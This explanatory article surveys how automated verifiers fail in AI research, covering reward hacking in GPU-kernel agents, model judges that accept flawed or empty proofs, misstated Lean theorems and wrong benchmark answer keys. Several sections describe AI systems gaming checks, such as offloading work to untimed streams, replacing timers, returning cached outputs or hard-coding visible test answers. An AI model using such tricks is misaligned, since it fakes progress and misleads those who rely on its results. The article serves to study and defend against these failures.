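In February 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system in which language models write kernels and improve them by evolutionary search. The company claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times over common PyTorch operations and published its kernels.

Outside users reran some of the kernels within days. Lucas Beyer, a researcher at OpenAI, reported that one kernel with a claimed 150-fold speedup ran three times slower than PyTorch. Sakana then acknowledged that its system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check. The exploit is consistent with the fault in which the reference output remains in memory. The company apologised, said it had strengthened the evaluation code and promised to revise its paper.

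Publishing the kernels made this correction possible, and other researchers could still use the archive afterwards. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*, a 2026 paper on kernel-writing agents, compared its own results on 59 problems with the archive of about 30,000 kernels. For each problem, a reviewing program checked the kernels marked as correct, starting with the fastest, and rejected any that gamed the test or only called PyTorch until one passed. The comparison still relied on Sakana's reported speedups rather than new measurements.

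In September 2025, Sakana's researchers published a more careful study, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun et al., 2025). They ran a newer system on 200 KernelBench tasks and measured an average speedup of 3.13x. Much of it came from loopholes in the tasks, which produced false speedups of 50x to 120x on some of them. When the researchers excluded all contaminated tasks, the average fell to 1.49x.

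A few tasks can have this effect because an average is sensitive to extreme values. If 40 of the 200 tasks were contaminated, for example, those 40 must have had an average speedup of about 9.7. Excluding contaminated tasks also removes any real improvements the system made on them, so 1.49 is not an exact measure of its performance. The remaining kernels may not be generally useful either, because KernelBench tested each one on inputs of a single size.

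Lange and colleagues therefore built a new benchmark, robust-kbench, which varies the inputs and the models' starting weights and measures running time in several ways. It also tests the backward pass, the part of a training step that computes how to change the model's weights. On this benchmark, their system achieved speedups of up to 2.5x on the forward pass and smaller speedups on the backward pass.

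They then timed some of the kernels on input sizes that the search had not used. A kernel for part of an image-recognition network kept its advantage, but kernels for two simpler operations became slower relative to PyTorch. These slowdowns don't necessarily indicate cheating, since a program that is fast for one size is still useful to anyone who needs that size. The speedups would be misleading only if someone presented them as general.

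### Training on speed: CUDA-L1 and Kevin

Li and colleagues used speedup as the reward in reinforcement learning. In their initial run, 82 of the 250 programs moved work to extra streams, and the overall speedup appeared to be 18-fold. Instructions in the prompt were not enough to prevent this, so they changed the timing code. They also found programs that reduced the size of the task or returned stored results. Some of the stored results were wrong but within the tolerance.

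After the repairs, the trained model reached an average speedup of 3.12 on an Nvidia A100. The median was 1.42 and the highest was 120, so a few very large values raise the average here too. Li and colleagues used all 250 KernelBench tasks, including those that METR's filters would have removed.

Li and colleagues also dealt with noise, which can make one of many equally fast kernels look faster than the others. Each program had a GPU to itself for 30 minutes, and the verifier ran it alternately with the reference in random order. The verifier divided the results into seven groups, discarded the measurement if the groups disagreed too much, and otherwise took the median of their averages. Any speedup above 3, or more than twice the previous best, had to be reproduced on another GPU to within 10%. These checks don't catch a program that moves its work to another stream, because the program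 gets the same false time on any GPU.

When a reward jumped suspiciously, a second language model compared the program with the three most similar cases in a database of known hacks. The researchers also expressed each reward in standard deviations from the mean and clipped it at 1.5. Clipping limits how much a single false positive can influence the policy, but it also limits the influence of a genuine breakthrough.

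Baronio and colleagues saw simpler hacks in their early experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model. Some programs copied the PyTorch reference. Others contained a broken CUDA kernel and an instruction to call PyTorch if it failed. The reward was zero for an incorrect program and 0.3 plus the speedup for a correct one, so a copy of the reference, with a speedup of about 1, received about 1.3.

Training used GRPO, which measures each reward in standard deviations from its group's average. This reinforced such copies especially strongly when the model could not yet write working kernels. If 15 attempts in a group of 16 fail, the reward for the only successful one is almost four standard deviations above the mean, whether that reward is 1.3 or 13, so the first copy of the reference is reinforced as strongly as an excellent kernel would be.

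Baronio and colleagues responded with a more capable model, QwQ-32B, and stricter rules. The stronger model hacked more subtly. When a task had a slow operation followed by several quick ones, it sometimes wrote a kernel only for the quick ones and left the slow one to PyTorch. The researchers then gave zero reward to any program that used PyTorch's own operators. The final model, Kevin, wrote a correct kernel for 82% of 100 new tasks, up from 56% before training. Its average speedup rose from 0.53 to 1.10, counting the best of 16 series of attempts at each task.

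### What Nvidia's benchmark rejected

Lin and colleagues count these faults in the most detail. Their benchmark has 235 tasks from 124 AI models, and they ran a group of coding agents on every task. The verifier combined checks during execution with a language model that read the code. It rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5%.

| Reason for rejection | Submissions | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
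| Calculating with reduced precision | 259 | 6.4% |
| Replacing timing functions | 134 | 3.3% |
| Moving work to other streams | 100 | 2.5% |
| Returning stored output | 67 | 1.6% |
| Other | 29 | 0.7% |

The last row covers the remaining cases, including background threads and programs that stopped doing the calculation after passing the correctness check once.

The most common reason is also the most debatable. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that some FP32 tasks do not need full precision, and they allow a program to calculate at lower precision if its inputs and outputs have the right format and it meets a tight tolerance. Some of the 259 submissions may therefore have been accurate enough for practical use, but replacing a timing function cannot be justified this way.

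The 14.5% is a rejection rate, so it leaves out any hacks that the verifier missed and may include legitimate programs that it rejected by mistake. The rate also depends on the agents, because agents that receive no reward for speed would have little reason to replace a timer.

### What a hardware limit can reveal

A GPU can perform only so many operations per second and move only so much data. The shortest possible running time is therefore

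T_min = max(operations / peak operations per second, bytes moved / peak bytes per second).

In an example from the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab, an H100 multiplies two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices in a 16-bit format. The calculation needs 2 × 4,096³ operations, or about 137 billion, and the chip can do at most 990 trillion per second, so the arithmetic takes at least 0.14 milliseconds. Reading both matrices and writing the result takes at least 0.03 milliseconds, so the minimum runtime is the larger of the two, 0.14 milliseconds. If PyTorch takes 0.42 milliseconds, no program that does this calculation can be more than about 3 times faster, and a claimed 150-fold speedup must be false.

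Like the upper bound for circle packings, this check doesn't require inspecting the candidate, but it catches only extreme errors. Suppose the limit is 50 microseconds, the existing program takes 100, and a new program takes 120 but moves half of its work to another stream that the timer doesn't measure. The measured time is then 60 microseconds, which is above the limit and implies a plausible speedup of 1.67, even though the new program is slower.

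SOL-ExecBench uses the limit in its score as well. If T_k is the new program's time and T_b the baseline's, the score is

S = 1 / (1 + (T_k − T_min) / (T_b − T_min)).

A program as fast as the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the limit scores 1. The score measures how much room for improvement remains, which a speedup does not. In the agents' results, the speedup over PyTorch had almost no correlation with the distance from the limit (0.10), and a program could be 10 times faster than PyTorch but more than 10 times slower than the limit. A large speedup can therefore be real if the baseline is slow. However, the score does not detect false timings, so the program in the previous example would score 0.83 instead of its true 0.42.

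The limit can also raise a false alarm, because it depends on how the reference program does the calculation. One KernelBench task multiplies a diagonal matrix (zero everywhere off the diagonal) by a full one. The reference program performs the whole multiplication. The model trained by Li and colleagues wrote a program that instead multiplies each row of the second matrix by the matching diagonal entry, which was 64 times faster. With the matrix size and format from the Stanford example, this shortcut needs about 0.02 milliseconds, one seventh of the supposed minimum for the full multiplication.

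Lin and colleagues note that their lower limits on running time account for the sizes of the inputs but not their values, so a program that exploits a pattern in the values could legitimately be faster. A verifier that automatically rejected any time below the limit could therefore discard an excellent solution. When a program beats the limit, Lin and colleagues review both the program and the limit.

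### Faster in the test but not in use

A kernel may be correct and honestly timed but still fail to speed up the model that uses it. Weco AI measured how often this happens in *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (reprinted in full in *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026). The company gave agents 43 KernelBench tasks and let them revise each program over 100 steps. The agents could see how fast each kernel ran on its own. A private test measured how fast a complete model trained when it used the kernel.

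The study counts a result as reward hacking if the visible speedup is above 1 but the private speedup is 1 or less, or if the private test fails. By this definition, 73.8% of the optimisations were hacks. Without any countermeasure, the rate was 70.5% for GPT-5.1-Codex, 81.0% for Gemini 3 Pro and 84.0% for Claude Opus 4.5.

The study's definition of a hack is very broad. Some programs did exploit the test, for instance by switching off the calculations that training needs. But suppose an agent doubles the speed of a kernel that accounts for 1% of a model's training time. Training speeds up by only 0.5%, and if a small timing error hid that gain, the study would count the honest improvement as a hack. It would also count a kernel that is no faster if noise put its visible speedup slightly above 1. The 73.8% is therefore better evidence that isolated timings predict real benefits poorly than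 that agents usually cheat.

The gap between the share of tasks that succeeded in the visible test and the share that succeeded in the private one grew with more search, from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100. The abstract calls these numbers hacking rates, but describing them as a gap fits the other results better. Zhao and colleagues suggest that agents find most legitimate improvements early and that later steps increasingly favour programs suited only to the visible test.

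They also asked the agents to review their own work for hacking. When a review followed every new best score, the hacking rate on the kernel tasks fell from 78.5% to 59.1%, but on a set of 10 algorithm problems it rose from 44.1% to 64.8%. Random reviews after 15% of steps also reduced hacking on the kernel tasks, but reviews after 10% or 20% of steps did not, so the benefit may depend on details that are hard to choose in advance.

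The main part of *SpecBench* includes a clearer case of a search selecting the wrong program. An agent had to write a C compiler. One early attempt was a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. A later program stored the correct output for each visible test in a table. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search kept it because its visible score was higher.

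However, hacking does not necessarily increase as agents improve themselves. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) used a similar design on a subset of KernelBench and found that the hacking rate fell over successive generations of agents that rewrote their own software. The kernel tasks were not used to choose those agents, and no score measured hacking directly. The paper could not determine which rewrites caused the decrease.

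### What strict checks reject

SOL-ExecBench prevents one kind of false timing by banning extra streams. Some legitimate programs use these streams to run independent calculations at the same time, so a submission may be unable to match a baseline that does so. Lin and colleagues accept this limitation because kernels for large language models usually gain little from several streams. The benchmark also relies on PyTorch's standard memory management, which can put other software at a disadvantage in tasks that use more than half of the GPU's memory.

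Baronio and colleagues used even simpler rules for Kevin. A program received no reward if it contained the Python keywords "try", "except" or "pass", since these had appeared in hacks. All three have ordinary uses, so these rules would also reject some correct kernels.

Whether a program is legitimate can depend on the benchmark. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab treats a call to cuBLAS, Nvidia's own library of fast matrix operations, as a hack, because KernelBench tests whether a model can write kernels. SOL-ExecBench accepts programs built on cuBLAS. Both rules are sensible, but a user who only wants a faster model would lose good solutions by rejecting cuBLAS calls.

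Language models can make mistakes as detectors too. Lange and colleagues used three of them to check kernels before testing: one predicted whether a kernel would compile, one whether it would access memory correctly, and one whether its results would be accurate. Their predictions were right 82%, 80% and 73% of the time, respectively, each on a set of 30 kernels. The system ran only the four most promising of every eight candidates, so it never tested good kernels that the models ranked too low. The filter still raised the share of valid forward-pass kernels among those tested from 55–70% to 80–85%.

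None of these papers measures how many legitimate programs its checks reject. The harm from rejecting them probably depends on whether the model can express the same idea in another form. A model can easily write a kernel without the word "try", and will learn to do so in training, much as the model in the earlier arithmetic experiment learned to answer in Chinese. But a program that is faster only because it uses two streams has no equivalent under a ban on streams, so the search cannot find that improvement.

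## Proofs and arguments: model judges and proof assistants

A verifier can measure a construction or run a program, but it can check a proof in ordinary language only by reading it. Comparing the final answer with an answer key isn't enough, because a wrong argument can end in the right answer and many proof problems have no final answer to compare. One false sentence can invalidate pages of correct work, and no simple program can find it. Researchers therefore either use a language model to judge the text or have the proof written in a formal language that a proof assistant can check. A model judge may accept an invalid proof. A proof assistant may accept a valid proof of a formal statement that doesn't match the original problem.

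### How a judge's score becomes a reward

The Chinese company MiniMax used language models as judges when training its M2 and M3 models to write proofs. The company's own account, *MaxProof*, describes the procedure for M3. The policy writes a group of proofs for the same problem. Software removes the preliminary reasoning from each proof and sends the proof to a judge along with the problem. The judge scores the proof from 0 to 1 for completeness and rigour, and that score becomes the reward for the whole proof.

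A continuous score is more informative than a pass or fail because it can show that one flawed proof is better than another. But when the scores in a group are close, small inconsistencies in the judge can look like real differences in quality. MiniMax therefore discards any group whose scores barely vary.

This procedure teaches mathematics only if the score depends on whether the mathematics is valid. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) trained model judges with reinforcement learning. The judges got better at grading proofs, but their precision on problems with a final answer did not improve. The researchers concluded that current models often reward the right style or procedure instead of valid mathematics.

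### Thirty nearly perfect proofs

For M2, MiniMax used a single judge with a grading scheme, and the scores rose steadily for hundreds of iterations. According to *How MiniMax Turned a Reward-Hacking Disaster Into Olympiad Gold* (2026), an AI-generated podcast about the company's technical report, the researchers then took thirty proofs that the judge had scored as almost perfect, with an average of 0.99. An independent expert accepted only five (17%) and found half partly correct and a third wrong. With half marks for the partly correct proofs, the average would have been about 0.42.

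With only thirty proofs, the true share of correct proofs among the judge's top scores could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 34%, assuming the thirty were selected at random. Even the upper end would be bad. It is also unclear whether the expert was human. The podcast describes a human, but in a related comparison MiniMax refers to an "independent oracle scorer", which could be another language model.

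The 17% applies only to proofs that the judge gave top scores, so it does not measure the judge's accuracy on all proofs. However, a search picks its result from those top-scoring proofs.

MiniMax also tracked how often the judge gave a proof at least 0.7 when the independent scorer gave it at most 0.3. This happened with about 2.9% of proofs early in training and 8.0% later. These figures look low compared with the audit because they are shares of all proofs, including those that both scorers rejected. For example, if the judge gave almost perfect scores to 24% of all proofs and a third of those were wrong, the wrong ones would make up 8% of all proofs.

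Meanwhile, the policy's style changed. The average proof grew from about 3,500 characters to 10,000, and 70–80% of proofs came to use the same headings, such as "Step 1" and "Verification". The share that opened with "We are given" rose from 10% to 90%. At the hardest points, the policy increasingly wrote phrases like "it can be shown" instead of a derivation. A long, tidy proof is more likely to contain the words in a grading scheme, so all these changes could raise the score without improving the argument.

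The podcast describes two of the false proofs. One problem was about covering a grid with a tile "shown in the figure", but the prompt had no figure. The policy assumed a two-by-two square tile, solved that problem carefully and got full marks. In the other proof, it skipped both main steps and concluded that the number 9 could not be written in a certain form, although one line of arithmetic shows that it can.

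### The redesigned verifier

For M3, MiniMax decided that avoiding false positives mattered more than average accuracy, even if the verifier then rejected more good proofs. The new verifier has four layers:

1. Simple rules give zero to obviously abnormal output, such as an excessively long proof, before any judge reads it.
2. A language model rewrites the proof in a standard format, so that the policy gains nothing from a judge's favourite headings.
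3. Three differently configured judges score the proof. They use more than one model, and some have a grading scheme while others look for errors without one.
4. The lowest of the three scores becomes the reward.

Suppose two of three judges give a false proof a score of 1.0 and the third gives it 0.2. The average is 0.73, but the minimum is 0.2. However, using the minimum also means that one harsh judge can give a correct proof a low score. If each judge independently accepted 20% of wrong proofs and 90% of correct ones, all three would accept only 0.8% of the wrong proofs, but they would also accept only 73% of the correct ones.

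MiniMax also trained M3 itself to find errors in proofs. The reward depended 70% on describing the right errors and 30% on the overall verdict, so a model could not score well by guessing the verdict from a proof's appearance. MiniMax's instructions required the judge to separate what the proof contained from what the judge had inferred. Otherwise, the judge could fill a gap itself and then give the proof credit for it. MiniMax says this requirement brought some of the largest gains.

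*MaxProof* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the company's technical report, describes an evolutionary search that combines these abilities. The search typically starts with 32 proofs of a problem, each judged four times, and then repairs or rewrites the best ones for up to ten rounds. It stops early only when at least two proofs have perfect scores, since a single perfect score could easily be a false positive. With this search, M3 scored 35 out of 42 on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and 36 out of 42 on the 2026 USA olympiad, both above the human gold-medal threshold. According to the podcast, single attempts without the search scored 27 and 26, and human reviewers found no false positives among the twelve submitted proofs.

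These results are encouraging, but they do not isolate the effect of the new verifier, because M3 differs from M2 in other ways and ran only once on each contest. The strict scoring also had drawbacks. On one problem, a proof stayed at six points out of seven because one judge kept giving it six while another gave it seven. On another problem, the search found a proof worth six points, but its final comparison of candidates chose one worth two.

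### Judges that accept an empty answer

Other judges have accepted answers that, unlike MiniMax's false proofs, had no content at all. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which researchers submitted only a single symbol, such as a colon, or a generic opening, such as "Thought process:", instead of an answer. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of these responses, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6% and OpenAI's o1 6.0%. Larger judges did not reliably accept fewer of them.

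Another study searched a judge's own likely outputs for text that would flip its verdict. That text raised the false positive rate above 90% for 22 of 24 combinations of judge and data set. This is an upper limit, since the search targeted the worst cases. With more realistic additions to an answer, the rate was 27.5–58% for judges based on Llama and at most 23% for those based on Qwen or Gemma.

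A policy can find such openings without help. When researchers trained one against a judge that wrongly accepted generic openings, 94% of the policy's outputs became "Thought Process:". In another experiment, five of ten training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly because the policy learned within about 170 steps to submit nothing. The judges in both experiments had a reference answer for comparison, which a judge of a new proof does not have.

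In that second setting, hardening the judge by training it further on text it had wrongly accepted cut the average number of false positives per run from 655 to 42. It also prevented all eight collapses that false positives had caused on two data sets. But a new search found new text that the hardened judges accepted 8.75–31% of the time. A different method, training a judge to reject answers that break off early, lowered the acceptance of empty formulas to 0.1%, but nobody has tested that judge as a reward during training. Hardening against known tricks is therefore worthwhile, but the model being trained may still find new ones during a long run.

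Judging gets harder as policies become more capable, even when they don't exploit the judge. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge without reference answers that rejected 68% of wrong responses from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones. The same judge rejected 49% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% for the easiest quarter. Open-ended search most needs the judge for strong models and hard problems, where these error rates are highest.

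### Why several judges share the same errors

The calculation for three judges assumed that they make mistakes independently. A shared flaw removes much of the benefit of using several judges. If 10% of wrong proofs contain a gap that every judge misses, all three will accept at least 10% of wrong proofs instead of 0.8%.

Judges can share a blind spot because they learned from similar text, all prefer a confident style, or all lack a figure that the problem refers to. MiniMax's M3 may also share blind spots with the verifier that trained it to write proofs, because it learned to find errors from that verifier's verdicts.

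Checking a proof repeatedly with the same model removes only errors that vary between attempts. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes a verifier that accepts a proof only if one trained model accepts it in all eight passes. If the passes are independent and each accepts a wrong proof half the time, the verifier accepts only 0.4% of wrong proofs. Under the same assumption, it rejects about a third of correct proofs if each pass accepts them 95% of the time. A gap that the model always misses still gets through all eight passes. The full system nonetheless did substantially better than GPT-5.5 on proofs held out from its training.

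Using different models may not help much either. The nine frontier judges, for example, were worth about two independent votes. By a standard formula, n judges are worth n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes, where ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges are worth two votes when ρ is about 0.44, and at that correlation a thousand judges would be worth less than 2.3.

Statistical methods for combining the votes have had mixed results. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, such methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual panel and a panel of independent judges. In another, a method that models the judges' common biases beat majority voting on most benchmarks. Neither study used the combined votes to train a policy.

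A check on the judge can also fail if the checker shares the judge's errors. In a creative writing experiment, researchers trained policies against judges that reason before scoring, and measured progress with a separate "gold" judge. The policies learned to write text that the gold judge also overrated. If MiniMax's independent scorer was a language model, comparing it with the training judge could have missed errors common to both.

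### What Lean guarantees

A proof assistant checks proofs without relying on a judge's opinion. Lean, the most widely used in AI research, is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check each step. A small program called the kernel does the checking, and a proof's length or elegance doesn't affect the result. New proofs can use definitions and theorems from a large library called Mathlib.

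Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, point out that a proof assistant's kernel certifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement. Somebody still has to translate the original problem into that statement, and the kernel cannot check whether the translation is right.

Consider an old question: is any fourth power the sum of three positive fourth powers? Euler conjectured in 1769 that none is. Somebody who wants a program to look for a counterexample might write this Lean statement:

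∃ a b c d : ℕ, a^4 + b^4 + c^4 = d^4

The Lean statement is that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has a solution in the natural numbers, but it omits the condition that a, b, c and d must be positive. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a search could prove the statement by setting all four to 0 and earn full reward. Requiring only a to be positive doesn't help, because 1⁴ + 0⁴ + 0⁴ = 1⁴. If a, b and c must all be positive, the statement matches the original question. The smallest solution is then 95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴, and mathematicians did not find any solution until the 1980s.

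A missing condition can also make a theorem's assumptions contradictory. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found a case in CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems. The formal statement was meant to make N the smallest period of a sequence, so it assumed that no number below N is a period. But it did not exclude 0, and every sequence repeats after a shift of 0, so no sequence could satisfy the assumptions. Since anything follows from a contradiction, a prover could derive the conclusion without doing any combinatorics.

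Lean's arithmetic rules cause similar trouble. To give every expression a value, Lean sets 2 − 3 to 0 for natural numbers and 2/0 to 0. A formula copied from a textbook can therefore look right but mean something different. This can make a statement easier to prove, or it can make a true theorem false, in which case the verifier rejects every correct answer to the original problem.

The software around the kernel can fail too. In versions of Lean before 4.20.0, a bug in the "apply?" command could cause Lean to report success for a theorem that the kernel had never checked in the normal way. At least three of the proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean proofs, relied on this bug. Another command, "native_decide", relies on Lean's compiler as well as the kernel, and compiler bugs have allowed proofs of false statements. A strict evaluation therefore bans such commands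 and checks which axioms each proof uses.

### The audit of five benchmarks

Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited five sets of Lean problems: miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench. The audit covered 13 data sets, including revised versions, with about 10,000 problems in total. Automatic checks for counterexamples, contradictory assumptions and risky arithmetic produced 4,833 findings.

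That number counts the checkers' findings, not wrong problems. Several data sets are versions of each other, so the same fault can be counted more than once. Many findings are only warnings, for example about a division whose denominator the checker could not prove to be nonzero. In 398 cases, about 8%, the checkers certified the fault mechanically. The checkers also miss some faults, because they cannot detect when a statement fails to match its source.

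Some faults came from the original problem, so even a perfect translation would preserve them. One ProverBench item asks for the whole-number solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy, defines u as y − 2x, and states that x + u√3 is always a power of 2 + √3. The correct expression is u + x√3. For x = 1 and y = 4, u is 2, so the correct expression gives 2 + √3 and the published one gives 1 + 2√3, which is not a power of 2 + √3.

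But a missing condition does not always matter. The audit criticises a ProofNet exercise for omitting a condition it describes as essential, that the vector space V is finite-dimensional. The exercise asks for a subspace of V that meets the null space of a linear map only at 0 and has the same image under the map as V. The axiom of choice, which Mathlib uses, guarantees such a subspace in infinite dimensions too. The formal statement differs from the textbook's but is still true and nontrivial, so reviewers of formal statements can also raise false alarms.

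Faults in the statements can push a prover's score up or down. Trivial statements raise it because they are too easy to prove, and false ones lower it because no sound method can prove them. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected some of the statements, scores moved in both directions.

### Misstatements that proofs exposed

Open problems are harder to state correctly because no finished proof exists to test the statement against. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection, started at Google DeepMind, of 7,559 Lean statements, 1,642 of which are tagged as open. That number changes as people solve problems or find old solutions. Contributors have corrected 291 misstatements. In 252 cases the original text was clear but the Lean translation was wrong, in 23 the text left out a convention that experts take for granted, and in 16 the text itself was wrong.

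One definition was meant to describe polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, but it required an odd coefficient for every power of x, including powers above the polynomial's degree. No polynomial could satisfy it, because those coefficients are 0, which is even.

Another problem is whether, for any two sets A and B of whole numbers from 1 to N, each with at least N^0.49 members, some sum of a number from A and a number from B must be composite. The source meant the question for large N, but the Lean version covered every N from 1 upwards. For N = 1, both sets are {1} and the only sum is 2, which is prime. A prover could therefore answer "no" without making any progress on the intended problem.

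The project uses such answers to audit its statements. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and other provers regularly try to prove and disprove the statements, and people inspect the results, which mostly reveal misstatements. A quick proof of a famous conjecture is therefore a reason to check the statement. This method finds only some errors, because provers will also fail to solve a misstatement that is as hard as the real problem.

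Errors can also be harmless. The Lean version of one Erdős problem had an unintended assumption that made it easier. The AI system Aristotle found a proof that never used the assumption, so the proof still settled the original problem.

A later audit of a frozen set of 100 statements from outside the open problems found 14 that did not match their source. Seven had changed slightly but were at least as hard as intended. Four were impossible to prove, so they could only lower a prover's score, and three were too weak, so they could raise it. The misstatements in this set were therefore more likely to cause false negatives than false positives. The audit may have missed some, so 14 is a minimum.

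### Combining review and formal checking

The two verifiers have different strengths:

| | Language-model judge | Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Typical false positive | A convincing proof with a gap | A valid proof of a misstated problem |
| Typical false negative | A correct proof that is hard or unusual | A correct argument that nobody has formalised |
| Main cost | Several model calls for every proof | Writing the formal statement and proof |
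| Reach | Any argument in ordinary language | Problems that Lean's libraries can express |

*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, ranks model judges below verifiers that execute a check, because experience can suggest that a judge is reliable but nothing guarantees it. The main advantage of a judge is that it can grade arguments that haven't been formalized. *OpenFrontiers* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2026) collected 12,151 records of research problems, almost all in mathematics, and only 16% came with a Lean statement. Even among the solved research problems in Formal Conjectures, only 42% have a known formal proof. A search that rewards only Lean proofs would not reward a correct argument that the policy could write in English but not in Lean. Formal proofs can also be expensive to find. Some of the agents that *Formal Conjectures* tested cost up to $100 per problem.

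People or language models can review the statement, and Lean can then check the proof. This works best if the statement is final before the search begins, because the policy then cannot influence what the reviewers read or learn to persuade them. The policy can still exploit any mistake they miss, in every rollout, so the review has to be thorough.

Yao and colleagues reviewed the Lean statements of 200 research problems in several steps. They first tried to prove or refute each statement with simple automatic methods, which failed on all of them. One AI agent then compared each statement with its source, and another looked for loopholes in the Lean code, though the two agents may have shared blind spots. Statements went through up to two rounds of repairs before entering the benchmark, where two independent programs check every submitted proof. Formal Conjectures requires review by people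 who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics, and accompanies new definitions with small test theorems. A test theorem stating that some polynomial has only odd coefficients would have exposed the faulty definition.

A statement that many people have already examined also helps when somebody claims a major result. After a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem about polynomial maps, was announced, a formal proof confirmed it against the statement already in the collection, so nobody had to wonder whether the claimants had adjusted the problem to fit their solution. *Formal Conjectures* still calls for people to inspect every proof of an open problem, in case it settles only a misstated version of the problem.

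The separation is weaker when a model writes the statement as well as the proof. Gupta and Joshi describe a system that takes the policy's most common answer to a question, translates the question and answer into Lean, and rewards the answer only if it finds a proof. Its precision was 84.5%, far below what one would expect from the kernel alone. It still trained policies about as well as correct answer keys did, with average scores of 35.40 and 35.56 in one comparison. An error rate of 15% would be much too high for claimed solutions to open problems, so a person should compare the statement with the original question before anyone announces the result.

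## Wrong answer keys and outdated records

A verifier can check a candidate without error and still return the wrong verdict if its reference is wrong. The reference may be an answer key, a best-known record or a label that marks a problem as open. Whoever wrote it may have made a mistake, and a correct record becomes outdated when someone beats it.

### Four faults in a reference

| Fault | Example | Usual effect |
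|---|---|---|
| The key was always wrong | The key says 41 and the answer is 42 | Hides progress, because the right answer fails |
| The key omits valid answers | The key lists one of several equally good constructions | Hides progress |
| Someone has since surpassed the record | The reference is from 2016 and a better result appeared in 2025 | Depends on how the verifier uses the record |
| The baseline is weaker than the best available method | A new program races a slow library function although a faster program exists | Inflates progress |

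A wrong answer key inflates a model's score only when the model gives the same wrong answer the key lists, but a wrong record can make results look either worse or better than they are. If an invalid construction holds the record, its score may be better than any valid construction can reach, and the search will dismiss real improvements. If somebody copied down a score worse than the true record, results that don't beat the true record can look new.

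The effect of an old record depends on whether the verifier wants candidates to match it or to beat it. In a Schur partition, one colours the whole numbers from 1 to N so that no solution of x + y = z has all three numbers in the same colour, and the aim is to make N as large as possible. Zhang (2026), in *The Endless Exam*, a benchmark of mathematical constructions, gives three published sizes for eight colours: 5,041 from a paper of 2000, 5,286 from 2021 and 5,362 from 2026. Suppose a verifier still uses 5,041, and a search returns one of these sizes today:

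| Size found today | Verdict if the answer must equal 5,041 | Verdict if the answer must exceed 5,041 | What the result really is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,041 | Right | No improvement | A rediscovery of the result from 2000 |
| 5,286 | Wrong | New record | A rediscovery of the result from 2021 |
| 5,400 (invented) | Wrong | New record | A new record |

The exact-match key marks both better answers wrong. The threshold accepts both, but it also credits the system with a result somebody else published in 2021. If the rule were "at least 5,041", even the construction from 2000 would count as a success.

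### Wrong keys in FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems maintained by the research institute Epoch AI. A program compares each final answer with an answer key. In June 2026, Epoch published a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The hardest tier launched with 50 problems and has 43 in the corrected version.

Errors like these can go unnoticed for a long time because they account for few of a weak model's failures. Suppose 10% of the keys are wrong and the errors fall evenly across easy and hard problems. A model that solves half the problems will score 45%. Only one in eleven of its failures will be a right answer marked wrong, so a researcher who reads a few failures may not find any. A model that solves 95% will score 85.5%, and about two thirds of its failures will be right answers. Wrong keys also narrow the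 gap between good models. Two models that solve 80% and 90% of the problems would score 72% and 81%.

No model can get close to 100% on a benchmark with many wrong keys unless it reproduces the errors. *SqueezeBench* (Manrique, Xia and Szeider, 2026) mentions that FrontierMath's maintainers now consider the hardest tier saturated. That would have been hard to conclude with the wrong keys still in place, since the last few failures could have been caused by errors in the keys.

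### Two audits of SWE-bench

SWE-bench tests whether a model can change existing software. Each task comes from a real change to a code repository. The model gets a description of the task and writes the code, and hidden tests serve as the answer key. Because programmers wrote these tests to check one particular change, they may reject other valid solutions.

OpenAI has audited two versions of SWE-bench. In early 2026, it examined 138 tasks that models often failed, out of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. At least 59.4% of the 138 had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. This rate applies only to the tasks OpenAI selected. The flawed tasks, about 82 in all, make up 16% of the benchmark, and the 362 tasks outside the audit could contain more.

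Picking tasks that models fail is an efficient way to find false negatives but a poor way to find false positives, because tests that accept wrong code let models pass. The audit also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training, which inflates scores. The benchmark scores therefore understated progress in some ways and overstated it in others, and the two errors may not cancel out.

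OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor. The pass rate of frontier models on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a second audit, of SWE-bench Pro, and withdraws the recommendation.

The sample for the second audit came from an automatic filter that read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts at all 731 tasks. It flagged 286 of them. Two groups then reviewed the flagged tasks separately:

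- Coding agents ran the tests and inspected the repository several times per task, and a researcher made the final judgment. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
- Five experienced software engineers reviewed each task, forming their own opinion before they saw the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

OpenAI's final estimate was about 30%. Nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true share could be higher. It could also be lower if the reviewers were too strict, since they knew that every task they saw had already been flagged.

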